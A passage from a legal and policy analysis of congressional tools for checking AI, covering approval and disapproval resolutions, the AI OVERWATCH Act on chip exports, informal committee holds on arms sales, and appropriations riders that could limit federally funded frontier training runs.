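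Opponents object that the bill would in effect revive the one-chamber veto, since either chamber could block a rule by not acting on it. There is a strong legal answer, which is that either chamber can refuse to pass any bill and an agency has no right to regulate beyond what Congress has granted. The practical objection, that a divided Congress could block rules without anyone having to defend a vote against them, is harder to answer. If AI training runs above the threshold needed the same approval, a deadlock would stop all of them, whatever their merits.

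An approval rule can also give a committee nearly the same veto that *Chadha* forbids. If the statute does not force a vote, the committee that receives the resolution can decline to act on it, using only its ordinary power over bills, and the training run stays illegal. A House majority can take the resolution out of committee with 218 signatures on a discharge petition, but these petitions rarely succeed. The fast-track rules in Breyer's proposal and the REINS Act would remove most of this power from committees. A drafter would have to choose between a reliable vote of the whole chamber and a strong committee.

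Approval has a second legal advantage. A resolution that disapproves one company's training run is a law aimed at that company, so the company could challenge it as a bill of attainder. If Congress declines to approve the run, it passes no new law, and the company remains under the same general ban as everyone else.

### Both rules in nuclear cooperation

US law already applies both rules to the same type of agreement, on nuclear cooperation. The United States normally needs such an agreement with another country, under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, before exporting reactors or nuclear fuel there. The section lists nine conditions for the agreement, including international inspections and limits on making weapons-usable material.

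An agreement that meets every condition can take effect after 90 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. If the president wants to exempt a country from any condition, the agreement needs a joint resolution of approval. The 90 days are days of "continuous session", which excludes longer recesses, so the actual wait can be months longer.

The nuclear cooperation agreement with India is an example of how the approval rule works. India could not meet the conditions because it had tested nuclear weapons and allowed inspections at only some of its nuclear sites. In 2006 Congress allowed an exemption but kept the final vote on the agreement. President George W. Bush submitted the text on 10 September 2008. The House approved it by 298 to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate followed by 86 to 13 on 1 October. Congress finished in three weeks because its leaders wanted the agreement.

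This division would suit a licensing system for AI better than either rule alone. A training run that met a published safety standard could start unless Congress objected, while one that needed an exemption could not start until Congress voted to approve it. It would matter a great deal who judged whether a developer had met the standard, because that official would in effect decide which rule applied.

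### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The main attempt to apply this procedure to AI policy concerns chip exports. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. On 18 December Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (H.R. 6875, 2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved such exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

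Mast's bill requires a licence for each export of advanced data-centre chips to "countries of concern", which include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. At least 30 days before approving a licence, the department must send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It must name the buyer and the number of chips, and certify that enforceable safeguards will keep the buyer from helping the country's military or intelligence services. It must also certify that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to US customers or the US lead in installed computing power.

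The department may not issue the licence if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. H.R. 6875 borrows the Senate's fast-track rules from the arms-sale law and gives a resolution priority in the House once a committee has reported it. Even so, if the Senate committee uses its ten days and the president takes the ten days, excluding Sundays, that the Constitution allows for a veto, only about eight days remain for the floor votes in both chambers and any override.

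The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended AI Overwatch Act on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The amended version added a category of "restricted" chips whose export to these countries the department must always refuse. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) compared the bill to the committee's review of arms sales since 1976.

On 30 April Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill with four colleagues. S. 4456, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), includes the ban and the waiting period but omits the joint resolution. In late June Mast offered a third version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

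| | H.R. 6875 as introduced | S. 4456 as introduced | Mast's June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 if notice comes between 10 July and 7 September | Same as S. 4456 |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fast-track rules | Yes | No | No |
| Permanent category of banned chips | No | Yes | Yes |

Under S. 4456, Congress could still pass a law to block a licence, but nothing would guarantee a vote, and opponents in the Senate could insist on 60 votes to end debate. The bill mainly gives the two committees information and time to object. Mast's amendment restores the resolution but leaves it to the chambers' ordinary procedures. The only licensing details it allows in a resolution are the type and number of chips and the buyer, which would keep other commercial details out of a public document.

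The ban is based on a chip's total processing performance, a score calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Under the Senate bill and Mast's amendment, chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence, and licences for chips that score 21,000 or more are automatically refused. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score above 21,000. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban starts at 4,800, so Nvidia could not avoid it by designing a new chip that scores just under 21,000.

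For the banned chips, the president would need a new law before any sale, which has the same effect as an approval rule. The H200 would remain under the weaker disapproval rule. Khawam would prefer notice and review for both groups, because inertia can keep a ban in force after the reasons for it are gone. Supporters of a ban can reply that review of arms sales has never stopped a determined president.

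### The objection from presidential power

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared a social media post that described the bill as an attack on the president's authority and commented, "Correct." The constitutional argument is that the president conducts foreign policy under Article II, and that foreign policy includes decisions about selling sensitive technology to a rival power.

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, replies that Article I gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. The president controls exports only because Congress has delegated that power in a series of statutes since 1949. Courts have never struck down the arms-sale procedure. Congress has also overruled an administration on technology exports to China. In the defence bill for fiscal year 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control over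 them from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

This reply is convincing for a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill. The Article II objection would be even weaker for private AI training within the United States, which involves no negotiation with a foreign government.

Mario Ottero of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argues against the bill on practical grounds in the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026). He writes that leading US chipmakers earn about two thirds of their revenue abroad and use it to pay for research. If Congress intervened in individual licences, he argues, buyers could no longer rely on US suppliers, and even allies might buy elsewhere. He thinks hearings and classified briefings are enough. But Ottero wrongly calls the procedure a "veto power", and the bill's reviews apply only to countries of concern. For other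 destinations, the bill exempts trusted US cloud companies from some existing licence requirements. His point about uncertainty is stronger for sales to China, where each licence could become a political dispute even if Congress almost never blocked one.

### The annual defence bill

Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. Congress can also pass the defence bill over a president's opposition, as it did in January 2021, when it overrode Trump's veto of that year's version by 81 to 13 in the Senate.

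The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) traces the early steps of this year's bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800 on 4 June by 44 to 12, and its Senate counterpart approved what became S. 4784 on 10 June by 18 to 9. On 30 June the House rejected the terms of debate for its bill, 198 to 224. The House had passed the bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's text with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

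Banks announced in July that he had secured the Act's inclusion in the Senate bill. The summary in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced chips, individual licences for other advanced chips, and certifications to Congress, but not a joint resolution. *Tech* (2026), a news article that his office reposted the next day, placed the Act in the manager's amendment, a package of changes the bill's leaders put together for the full Senate. Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the bill, because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

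On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders. According to the same article, the measures would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.

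As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill. The 30-day window suggests that negotiators have kept something like Mast's procedure, but until the text is released, it is unclear whether a resolution of disapproval would get a guaranteed vote, or whether the provision will be included at all. Last year the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve US customers first, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

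### Training abroad and training at home

The AI OVERWATCH Act covers exports to adversaries but not AI training in the United States. A US developer could buy any number of the same chips and start a frontier training run in its own data centre without telling either committee.

The Act could still affect training in China. Khawam estimates that the January rule would let Chinese buyers acquire nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, enough to train models that match or exceed the leading American ones. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If one developer could connect all 900,000 and use 40 per cent of their speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three days. Under the Act, Congress could block those exports, but for each H200 licence it would need two thirds of both chambers to overrule a president who wanted the sale.

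The final bill may reach somewhat further. Faisal reports that it also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which would let Congress limit some training by foreign companies on chips that never enter China. The rule would still depend on who uses the chips, not on the size of the training run or the dangers of the resulting model.

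## Informal holds by committee leaders

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution, but a single committee chair or ranking member can often delay one by telling the State Department that they object. Such an informal objection, called a hold, has no legal force and lasts only as long as the agency chooses to respect it. Through holds and similar understandings, committees have kept much of the power that *Chadha* denied them.

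### The tiered review of arms sales

The practice began on 18 February 1976, when the Defense Department promised Congress in a letter that it would give classified notice of planned arms sales before the formal notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). In 2012 the State Department reorganised the process as a "tiered review". It now confidentially tells the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer.

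During this time, committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into who will use the weapons and why the administration wants to sell them. The department normally waits until the chair and ranking member of both committees have cleared the sale, so any of these four people can hold it up. To get a hold lifted, the department answers their questions, offers assurances or changes the terms. A hold has no time limit. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said he would clear one sale to Israel "when I get my questions answered", as quoted in The Hill's *Meeks says he will greenlight arms sale to Israel*.

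The State Department's inspector general wrote in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify" Congress of a sale that is under a hold, but that the law allows it to. Khawam thinks the system has lasted because both sides gain from it. The executive hears objections early and avoids a public dispute that could offend the buyer, while committee leaders gain influence without a floor vote. Ranking members gain the most, since their party would usually lose that vote. The Congressional Research Service says opposition during consultations has changed the timing and contents of some sales. Because the process is confidential, outsiders cannot count the sales that officials dropped.

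### Committee approvals after *Chadha*

Congress also kept writing committee vetoes into statutes. In *The Legislative Veto* (1993), Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 200 new legislative vetoes between the ruling in June 1983 and October 1992. Most require an agency to get approval from named committees, often the Appropriations Committees, before it takes some action. The count had passed 400 by the time of the service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005). A later survey, cited in the service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013.

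Presidents have signed these laws while declaring the approval clauses void. In 1991 George H. W. Bush wrote that he would treat such clauses as having "no legal force or effect". Courts would not enforce them either. Agencies often comply anyway, and an episode at NASA in 1984 shows why.

Congress had set spending ceilings for individual NASA programmes, which NASA could exceed with the Appropriations Committees' permission. When he signed a spending bill containing seven committee-approval clauses in July 1984, President Reagan implied that agencies could notify the committees and then do as they liked. The House Appropriations Committee responded that it would repeal both the approval clause and NASA's authority to exceed the ceilings. NASA would then have needed a new Act of Congress each time it wanted to exceed a ceiling.

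On 9 August NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees offering a compromise. Congress would delete the approval clause from the law and move the ceilings to the accompanying explanatory report, which is not legally binding. In return, NASA would not exceed any ceiling without the committees' prior approval. The committees kept their veto, but it was now based on Beggs's letter, so a court had no statutory clause to strike down. Fisher found that NASA was still keeping its promise nine years later.

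A dispute over foreign aid showed the White House budget office that the committees' threat was credible. In 1987 its director, James Miller, objected to a clause that required committee approval before officials moved aid money between accounts. The office backed down when the House committee threatened to remove the power to move money. Miller repeated the objection a year later, and Congress deleted both the clause and the power. In 1989 the two sides agreed that officials would give the committees 15 days' notice before moving money. The administration could legally ignore an objection, but it would probably lose the power again the next year.

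An agency may also defer to a committee voluntarily. A regulation of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, allowed it to sell certain surplus property after 35 days if the committees had made no adverse comment. A lower court considered this a committee veto. In *City of Alexandria v. United States* (1984), a federal appeals court reversed that decision and found "nothing unconstitutional" in an agency's choice to respect the committees' objections.

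Secretary of State James Baker went further in 1989. To get $50 million in aid for the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, he agreed that part of it would go out only if party leaders and the relevant committees sent letters of approval. Four members of Congress sued over the deal, but a court dismissed the case, partly because they lacked standing.

An AI licensing agency could presumably defer to committees in the same way. However, a developer whose licence was delayed would find it easier to establish standing to sue than those four members did. It could argue that the agency had acted on a committee leader's wishes rather than the criteria in the licensing law.

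### When the executive stops complying

According to Fisher, agencies comply because they deal with the same committees every year. If an official ignores an objection, Congress may cut the agency's budget or pass a stricter law, and the Senate can delay its nominees. A president has less to lose from a confrontation. Holds are therefore most likely to fail when the White House itself wants the decision to go ahead and the objecting member has few ways to retaliate.

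Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, held up several arms packages for Israel, some from October 2024, and the Biden administration respected the holds. On 7 February 2025 the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8.4 billion in sales anyway, according to JINSA's *President Trump Must Use Every Tool to Speed Up Arms for Israel*. JINSA, a think tank that supports close military ties with Israel, points out that no law required the State Department to honour the holds. The committee's informal review was still under way, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump administration moves to send $8 billion in arms to Israel* (2025).

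JNS's *Administration acts to arm Israel and signals a desire to reform US* defends the decision, arguing that the administration had waited long enough. Both Republican chairs supported the sales, and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, had lifted her hold. The department had answered questions from Meeks and offered briefings. The article also disputes his claim that the administration had bypassed Congress, since the formal review was still to come. That is legally correct, but the review gave Meeks little help because the House chair wanted the sales and the president would probably have vetoed a resolution of disapproval. Khawam notes that Congress had no other statutory way to enforce the hold.

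Meeks could not make the threat that the Appropriations Committee made in 1984, because the law lets a sale go ahead after 15 or 30 days even if the State Department and a committee leader fail to agree. In NASA's case, the law would have forbidden the extra spending without an agreement between the agency and the committees.

The administration did this again within months. Meeks had placed a hold on arms for the United Arab Emirates and any other country fuelling the war in Sudan, but the department notified Congress of more than $1 billion in sales to the Emirates. He and a colleague responded with resolutions of disapproval (*House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks, Jacobs Introduce Joint*). The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* called holds one of Congress's few practical ways to intervene in arms sales, and warned that reforms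 to speed up sales could weaken oversight further. In early 2026 Meeks had one hour's warning before formal notice of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026).

Officials have also used the emergency waiver, which skips the formal waiting period as well as the informal hold. Secretary of State Marco Rubio invoked it for Israel in February 2025 and for Israel and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin for Abusing Emergency Authorities to Bypass Congress* describes another use of the waiver in 2026, for more than $25 billion in arms. According to Meeks, only one of those cases included weapons ready for immediate export.

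In June 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a sale of more than $700 million in equipment to Turkey without answering Rep. Gregory Meeks's questions, and this time it didn't claim an emergency. In *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Issues Statement on State Department Bypassing* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026), Meeks complains that officials gave no written reason and that delivery was years away. He is describing a decision he opposed, but if his account is accurate, the department no longer thought it needed to claim an emergency to override him.

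Even so, holds can cause delay. Shaheen began blocking a $2.8 billion arms sale to Israel in July 2026 and was still blocking it in September, as Everett and Mueller (2026) reported in *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel*. Meeks announced his own hold on 16 September because of how Israel might use the bombs in crowded areas of Gaza and Lebanon. In *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs*, Lee (2026) expected Meeks's objection to make little difference, since Rubio could declare an emergency. The State Department may take more care with Shaheen because the Senate, unlike the House, confirms its ambassadors and senior officials, but the public record is too thin to be sure.

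### Holds on AI licences

The nearest equivalent in AI policy would be a hold on chip exports. If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes in roughly its current form, the Commerce Department will have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before it licenses certain sales to China. Their leaders could ask for earlier, informal notice and try to place holds. The department has some reason to cooperate, since the Banking Committee considers nominees to run its export-control bureau. But Khawam doubts that the arms-sale custom would carry over, because the Act is meant to constrain an administration that opposes the policy behind it. He warns that without an informal stage, Congress would have to let sales through unexamined or block them on incomplete information.

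Frontier training runs don't require a licence, so committee leaders have none to hold up. If Congress created one, the strength of a hold would depend on how much the licensing agency needed from the committee. A new agency would need the committee's goodwill most if it had a small annual budget, a head confirmed by the Senate, and a licensing power that expired every few years unless Congress renewed it. It could ignore the committee more safely if it had permanent powers and was funded by licence fees. Congress can therefore strengthen informal holds without mentioning them, by making the agency return regularly for money and authority.

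The number of people who could place a hold would also need limiting. For arms sales there are four. Frontier AI already falls under about four committees in each chamber, which gives:

4 committees × 2 chambers × 2 leaders = 16 possible holds

If the agency respected every hold, one determined member could stop almost any training run, but if it could choose which holds to respect, it would respect those from its allies. Congress would have to settle on one committee in each chamber for the custom to work.

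A company that needs no licence could ignore a hold without breaking any law. The committee's chair could respond with a subpoena, a hostile hearing or a bill to require licences, but a ranking member could do little beyond criticising the company in public. The threat of a bill is weak while Congress seems unlikely to pass it. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the executive branch, but the executive tests models, buys AI services and decides on export licences, none of which a committee leader directly controls.

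A committee could still seek a promise like the one Beggs made. A developer might agree in writing to report each training run above a compute threshold and to wait 30 days if a committee leader raised a safety concern. But NASA made its offer to avoid something worse, and a developer that is already free to train faces no similar threat. Congress could offer a benefit in exchange, such as protection from conflicting state laws. If the statute made that benefit depend on a committee's consent, however, it would again create a committee veto. A purely voluntary promise avoids this problem, but rivals that made no promise could keep training during the wait.

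### Whether to write holds into law

Khawam argues against codifying holds. He thinks they work because they are voluntary and confidential, which lets officials withdraw a proposal without a public defeat. A law that made holds binding would also give one committee leader a veto, which would have even less claim to validity than the House vote in *Chadha*. If the law let the leader only delay decisions, that power would resemble the second airport board's, which the D.C. Circuit rejected because the board could choose which decisions to delay.

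One objection is that an unwritten hold gives way when the president badly wants to go ahead, which is when a check matters most. A president who saw a training run as vital to competition with China would have little reason to respect a hold on it. The record since February 2025 supports this objection, but it does not show that a binding hold would work better, because a court would probably strike it down.

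Congress has more room to write a weaker rule that only delays executive action. Under a 1984 law on government contracts, a losing bidder can protest to the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, and the contract generally pauses during the review. Two federal appeals courts upheld this arrangement. They relied on the limited length of the pause and on the executive's power to go ahead in urgent cases, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its 2026 report on oversight after *Chadha*. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such pauses. An AI law could similarly let an outside safety evaluator's complaint pause a licence for a fixed time, and let the executive override the pause.

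It could also leave holds voluntary but require the agency to brief the committee and answer its leaders' objections in writing before issuing a licence. This would prevent a repeat of the Turkish sale as Meeks describes it, in which officials overrode an objection without explaining why, although a determined president could still override one.

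## Control through spending

Agencies respect a committee leader's hold partly because they need money from Congress every year. Congress can also use that money to control agencies directly. Under Article I of the Constitution, the executive can take money from the Treasury only if a law has appropriated it, meaning Congress has allowed officials to spend a certain sum for a certain purpose. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

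Spending restrictions avoid the problem in *Chadha* because both chambers pass them and the president signs them. A president has to accept or veto a spending bill as a whole, and a veto can shut down the agencies the bill funds. Presidents therefore often sign bills with restrictions they dislike.

### Line items, riders and frozen money

A line item sets the amount for one purpose, but spending laws usually give an agency large totals and leave the details to an explanatory statement. Agencies normally follow the statement, although it is not legally binding. The 2026 law for the Commerce Department and other agencies, printed as a bill in the Congressional Record (2026), gives NIST about $1.25 billion for research and technical services. The statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, sets aside "no less than" $55 million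 for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The $10 million is a maximum, so the administration could give the center less and still follow the statement.

A rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids a use of the money or sets conditions on it. One long-standing rider bars the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Federal law still bans the drug, but in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with state law could use the rider to halt their prosecutions.

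Congress can also freeze money until an agency hands over information. Under the 2026 law, the FBI cannot commit some of the money for a new headquarters until it sends the Appropriations Committees its architectural and engineering plan. The committees review the plan but cannot reject it, so the clause is not a committee veto.

Reprogramming means moving money between purposes within an account. Under section 505 of the same law, agencies must notify the Appropriations Committees 30 days before they use reprogrammed money to start a programme, or to expand one by more than $500,000 or 5 per cent, whichever is less. Some bills require the committees' consent. Under a draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026), the transport secretary "must obtain reprogramming approval" from the committees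 before using certain powers. Courts would not enforce this requirement, because it is a committee veto.

Most riders expire with the fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September, and Congress usually passes the next spending laws late. The 2026 law took effect on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the year it funded (govinfo, *Public Law 119-74*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five bills for fiscal year 2027 on 16 November. Temporary spending laws normally carry old riders forward during such gaps, but a new rider has to wait for the full-year law.

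### The Boland amendments

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration secretly supported the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress responded with a series of spending restrictions named after Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. From 21 December 1982, the CIA and the Defense Department could not spend money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, according to the Reagan Library's *Boland Amendment Provisions*. The administration kept funding the Contras and said it had other aims, such as stopping arms shipments to rebels in El Salvador. For fiscal year 1984 Congress instead capped Contra funding at $24 million, according to another Reagan Library file.

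On 3 October 1984 Congress cut off the aid with a new rider that barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" from giving direct or indirect support. Administration officials later relied on an argument, found in a White House file at the Reagan Library, that it was unclear whether the National Security Council (NSC), the president's own foreign policy staff, counted as an intelligence agency.

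Oliver North, a Marine officer on the NSC staff, helped run a private supply network for the Contras during the ban. The president's aides raised about $34 million from other countries, mostly Saudi Arabia. North's network also received private donations and diverted at least $3.8 million from secret arms sales to Iran. When the scheme became public in November 1986, Congress had already approved $100 million for the Contras. Prosecutors won convictions for offences such as obstructing Congress and destroying documents, but none for breaking the spending ban.

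The wording of the ban changed five times in four years, which made it easier for officials to claim they had misunderstood it. Outside money was the larger weakness. An AI project could attract far more outside money than the Contras did, because the companies with the most interest in the result are among the richest in the world.

### The Wolf amendment

Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget, had more success with a narrower rider. Since 2011 the rider has barred NASA and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has renewed it regularly, and it is section 526 of the 2026 law. The agencies can make an exception if they consult the FBI and certify that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and won't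 knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. They must send the certification to the Appropriations Committees at least 30 days in advance.

OSTP defied the rider almost at once by meeting Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use spending limits to control the president's diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that OSTP had illegally spent about $3,500. No official faced charges, but Congress cut the office's next budget by about a third.

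NASA has been more cautious than the rider requires. In 2013 it turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets, and Wolf complained that the agency had misread his rider, which did not cover meetings involving many countries. Ten years later NASA used the certification process to let researchers it funds apply for Moon samples from a Chinese mission.

Wolf's rider has lasted because it names two agencies and one clear activity, and because NASA had no other source of money for a joint programme with China. Like any spending restriction, it does not stop companies from using their own money to deal with China, though other laws may.

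### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

A legislature can refuse money for a project only if its members know what the money is for. The US government first spent money on atomic research in February 1940, when it provided $6,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 28 December 1942 President Roosevelt approved the investment that brought spending on factories, towns and research to about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

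In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) explained how the War Department obtained money for the Manhattan Project. Robert Patterson was the department's under secretary, and he wrote on 25 February 1945, when the project employed about 120,000 people. The money came from the Army Corps of Engineers' budget and a general heading called "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, officials told a House subcommittee that the large requests were for a secret project, which they described only in general terms. Two weeks before the memo, they asked another subcommittee for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". They said they had spent $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object.

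Albert Engel, a Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, told Patterson that members had a duty to ask what the department was buying, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress approved $800 million for the project in 1944, and that only eight legislators knew of it.

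In theory, those few leaders could have stopped the bomb by refusing the money. The other members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. A president who wanted to hide an AI project today could put it in the classified part of the defence budget, and Congress's control would then depend on what officials told a few members in secret briefings.

### Public and private spending on AI

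Private companies are the main funders of AI, whereas the US government paid for the atomic bomb. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Most of this is for data centres, but the total also includes Amazon's warehouses and non-AI computing. The federal sums in the table come from one-year budgets, except the research pledge, which *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported in July.

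| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| Federal pledge for AI in government-backed research | $5 billion |
| NIST's AI research and measurement, fiscal year 2026 | At least $55 million |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |

Even if the whole $5 billion went on computing, it would be less than 1 per cent of what the four companies are spending this year. They spend the center's annual allocation about every seven minutes:

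$720 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year = about $1.4 million a minute

The center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about an eighth as much funding as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration requested $28 million for it for fiscal year 2027, up from $11 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, so the center would still need an appropriation each year.

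### Which training runs a rider could stop

Government laboratories already have computers large enough for a training run above 10^26 operations. El Capitan, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons supercomputer in California, has about 44,000 main processors that can each perform roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 66 days. Congress pays for the machine, its staff and its electricity, so a rider could forbid using it for such a run.

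Congress would have similar control over a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A congressional commission on relations with China proposed such a project in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* describes the commission's plan to give leading AI and data-centre companies long-term federal contracts and funding. The companies would depend on Congress for the contract money, but they could continue without it if investors funded them instead.

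In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An appropriations rider could stop the department from paying for training under such a contract, but the company could train the same model with its own money and then sell the department access.

A rider has no direct effect on a training run that a company funds itself. But if Congress banned large runs without a licence, a rider could block them by barring the licensing agency from spending money to process applications. Congress has done this with gun rights. Federal law lets people who have lost the right to own a gun, such as through a felony conviction, apply to get it back. From 1992, riders barred the federal firearms bureau from spending money on individual applications. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an applicant could not go to court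 instead, because the bureau had never denied the application. This left individuals still subject to the ban and unable to use this law to lift it.

A rider against AI licences could stop every new run above the threshold in the same way. But if the licensing law treated an application as approved when the agency failed to answer in time, cutting the agency's money would let every run go ahead. The government could also get around such a rider by giving the work to other officials, as the Justice Department did in 2025 when it took the gun applications away from the firearms bureau.

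### Procurement, taxes, land and power

Congress can also try to influence private training by withholding benefits. The 2026 law already bars several agencies from buying sensitive information systems until they have checked the systems for risks such as foreign sabotage. A similar clause could stop agencies from buying models from any developer that had trained above a threshold without telling Congress. This would matter most to companies that want defence work. But the four Pentagon contracts together were worth at most $800 million, so a developer with strong commercial sales could afford to lose its share. The ban could also leave the government with worse models than private companies use.

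Tax rules involve larger sums. A law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of over several years. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of chips and Congress denies it the immediate deduction because it trained a model without giving notice. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, the deduction would still save the company $2.1 billion in tax, but part of the saving would come later. On the standard five-year schedule, with future money discounted at 8 per cent a year, the delay would cost about $260 million, or 2.6 per cent of the price of the chips. Few developers would give up a frontier run to avoid that cost. Denying the deduction entirely would cost the company the full $2.1 billion and might change some decisions. Either measure would need a new law, which would go through the tax-writing committees.

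Data centres need land and electricity, and the federal government can supply both. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. An appropriations rider could forbid the department to spend money on leases there, or require developers to give notice of large training runs as a condition of each lease. Developers could build on private land instead, as they mostly do now. Federal electricity is hard to control through appropriations. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the government's largest electricity producer, is funded by its customers and receives no appropriation that Congress could cut.

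### A sample rider

For runs that the government pays for, a lawful rider could read:

> No department or agency may use funds made available by this or any other Act to train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, or to pay another party to do so, unless the head of the agency has sent the Committees on Appropriations a safety report on the training at least 30 days before it begins.

The committees would receive information and time to respond but could not refuse consent, so the rider would survive *Chadha*. The words "this or any other Act" extend the rider to money from other spending laws. A House bill on congress.wiki uses the same words to stop the tax authority from building a free filing service without the approval of four committees. The AI rider still has several loopholes.

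| Loophole | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | An agency trains one model in two stages of 9 × 10^25 operations | Count all the computation behind a model, including earlier versions |
| Outside money | A company donates the cost of a run in a federal laboratory | Cover gifts and the use of federal staff, buildings and computers |
| Exchange | An agency leases out land in return for computing time | Cover leases and exchanges |
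| Later purchase | A company trains at its own expense and an agency buys the model | Ban the purchase of models trained without a report |
| Expiry | A run starts after the fiscal year ends, before Congress renews the rider | Make the rule permanent |

The risk from gifts is real. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Pentagon accepted a $130 million private donation toward soldiers' pay. An AI company could offer computing time instead of cash.

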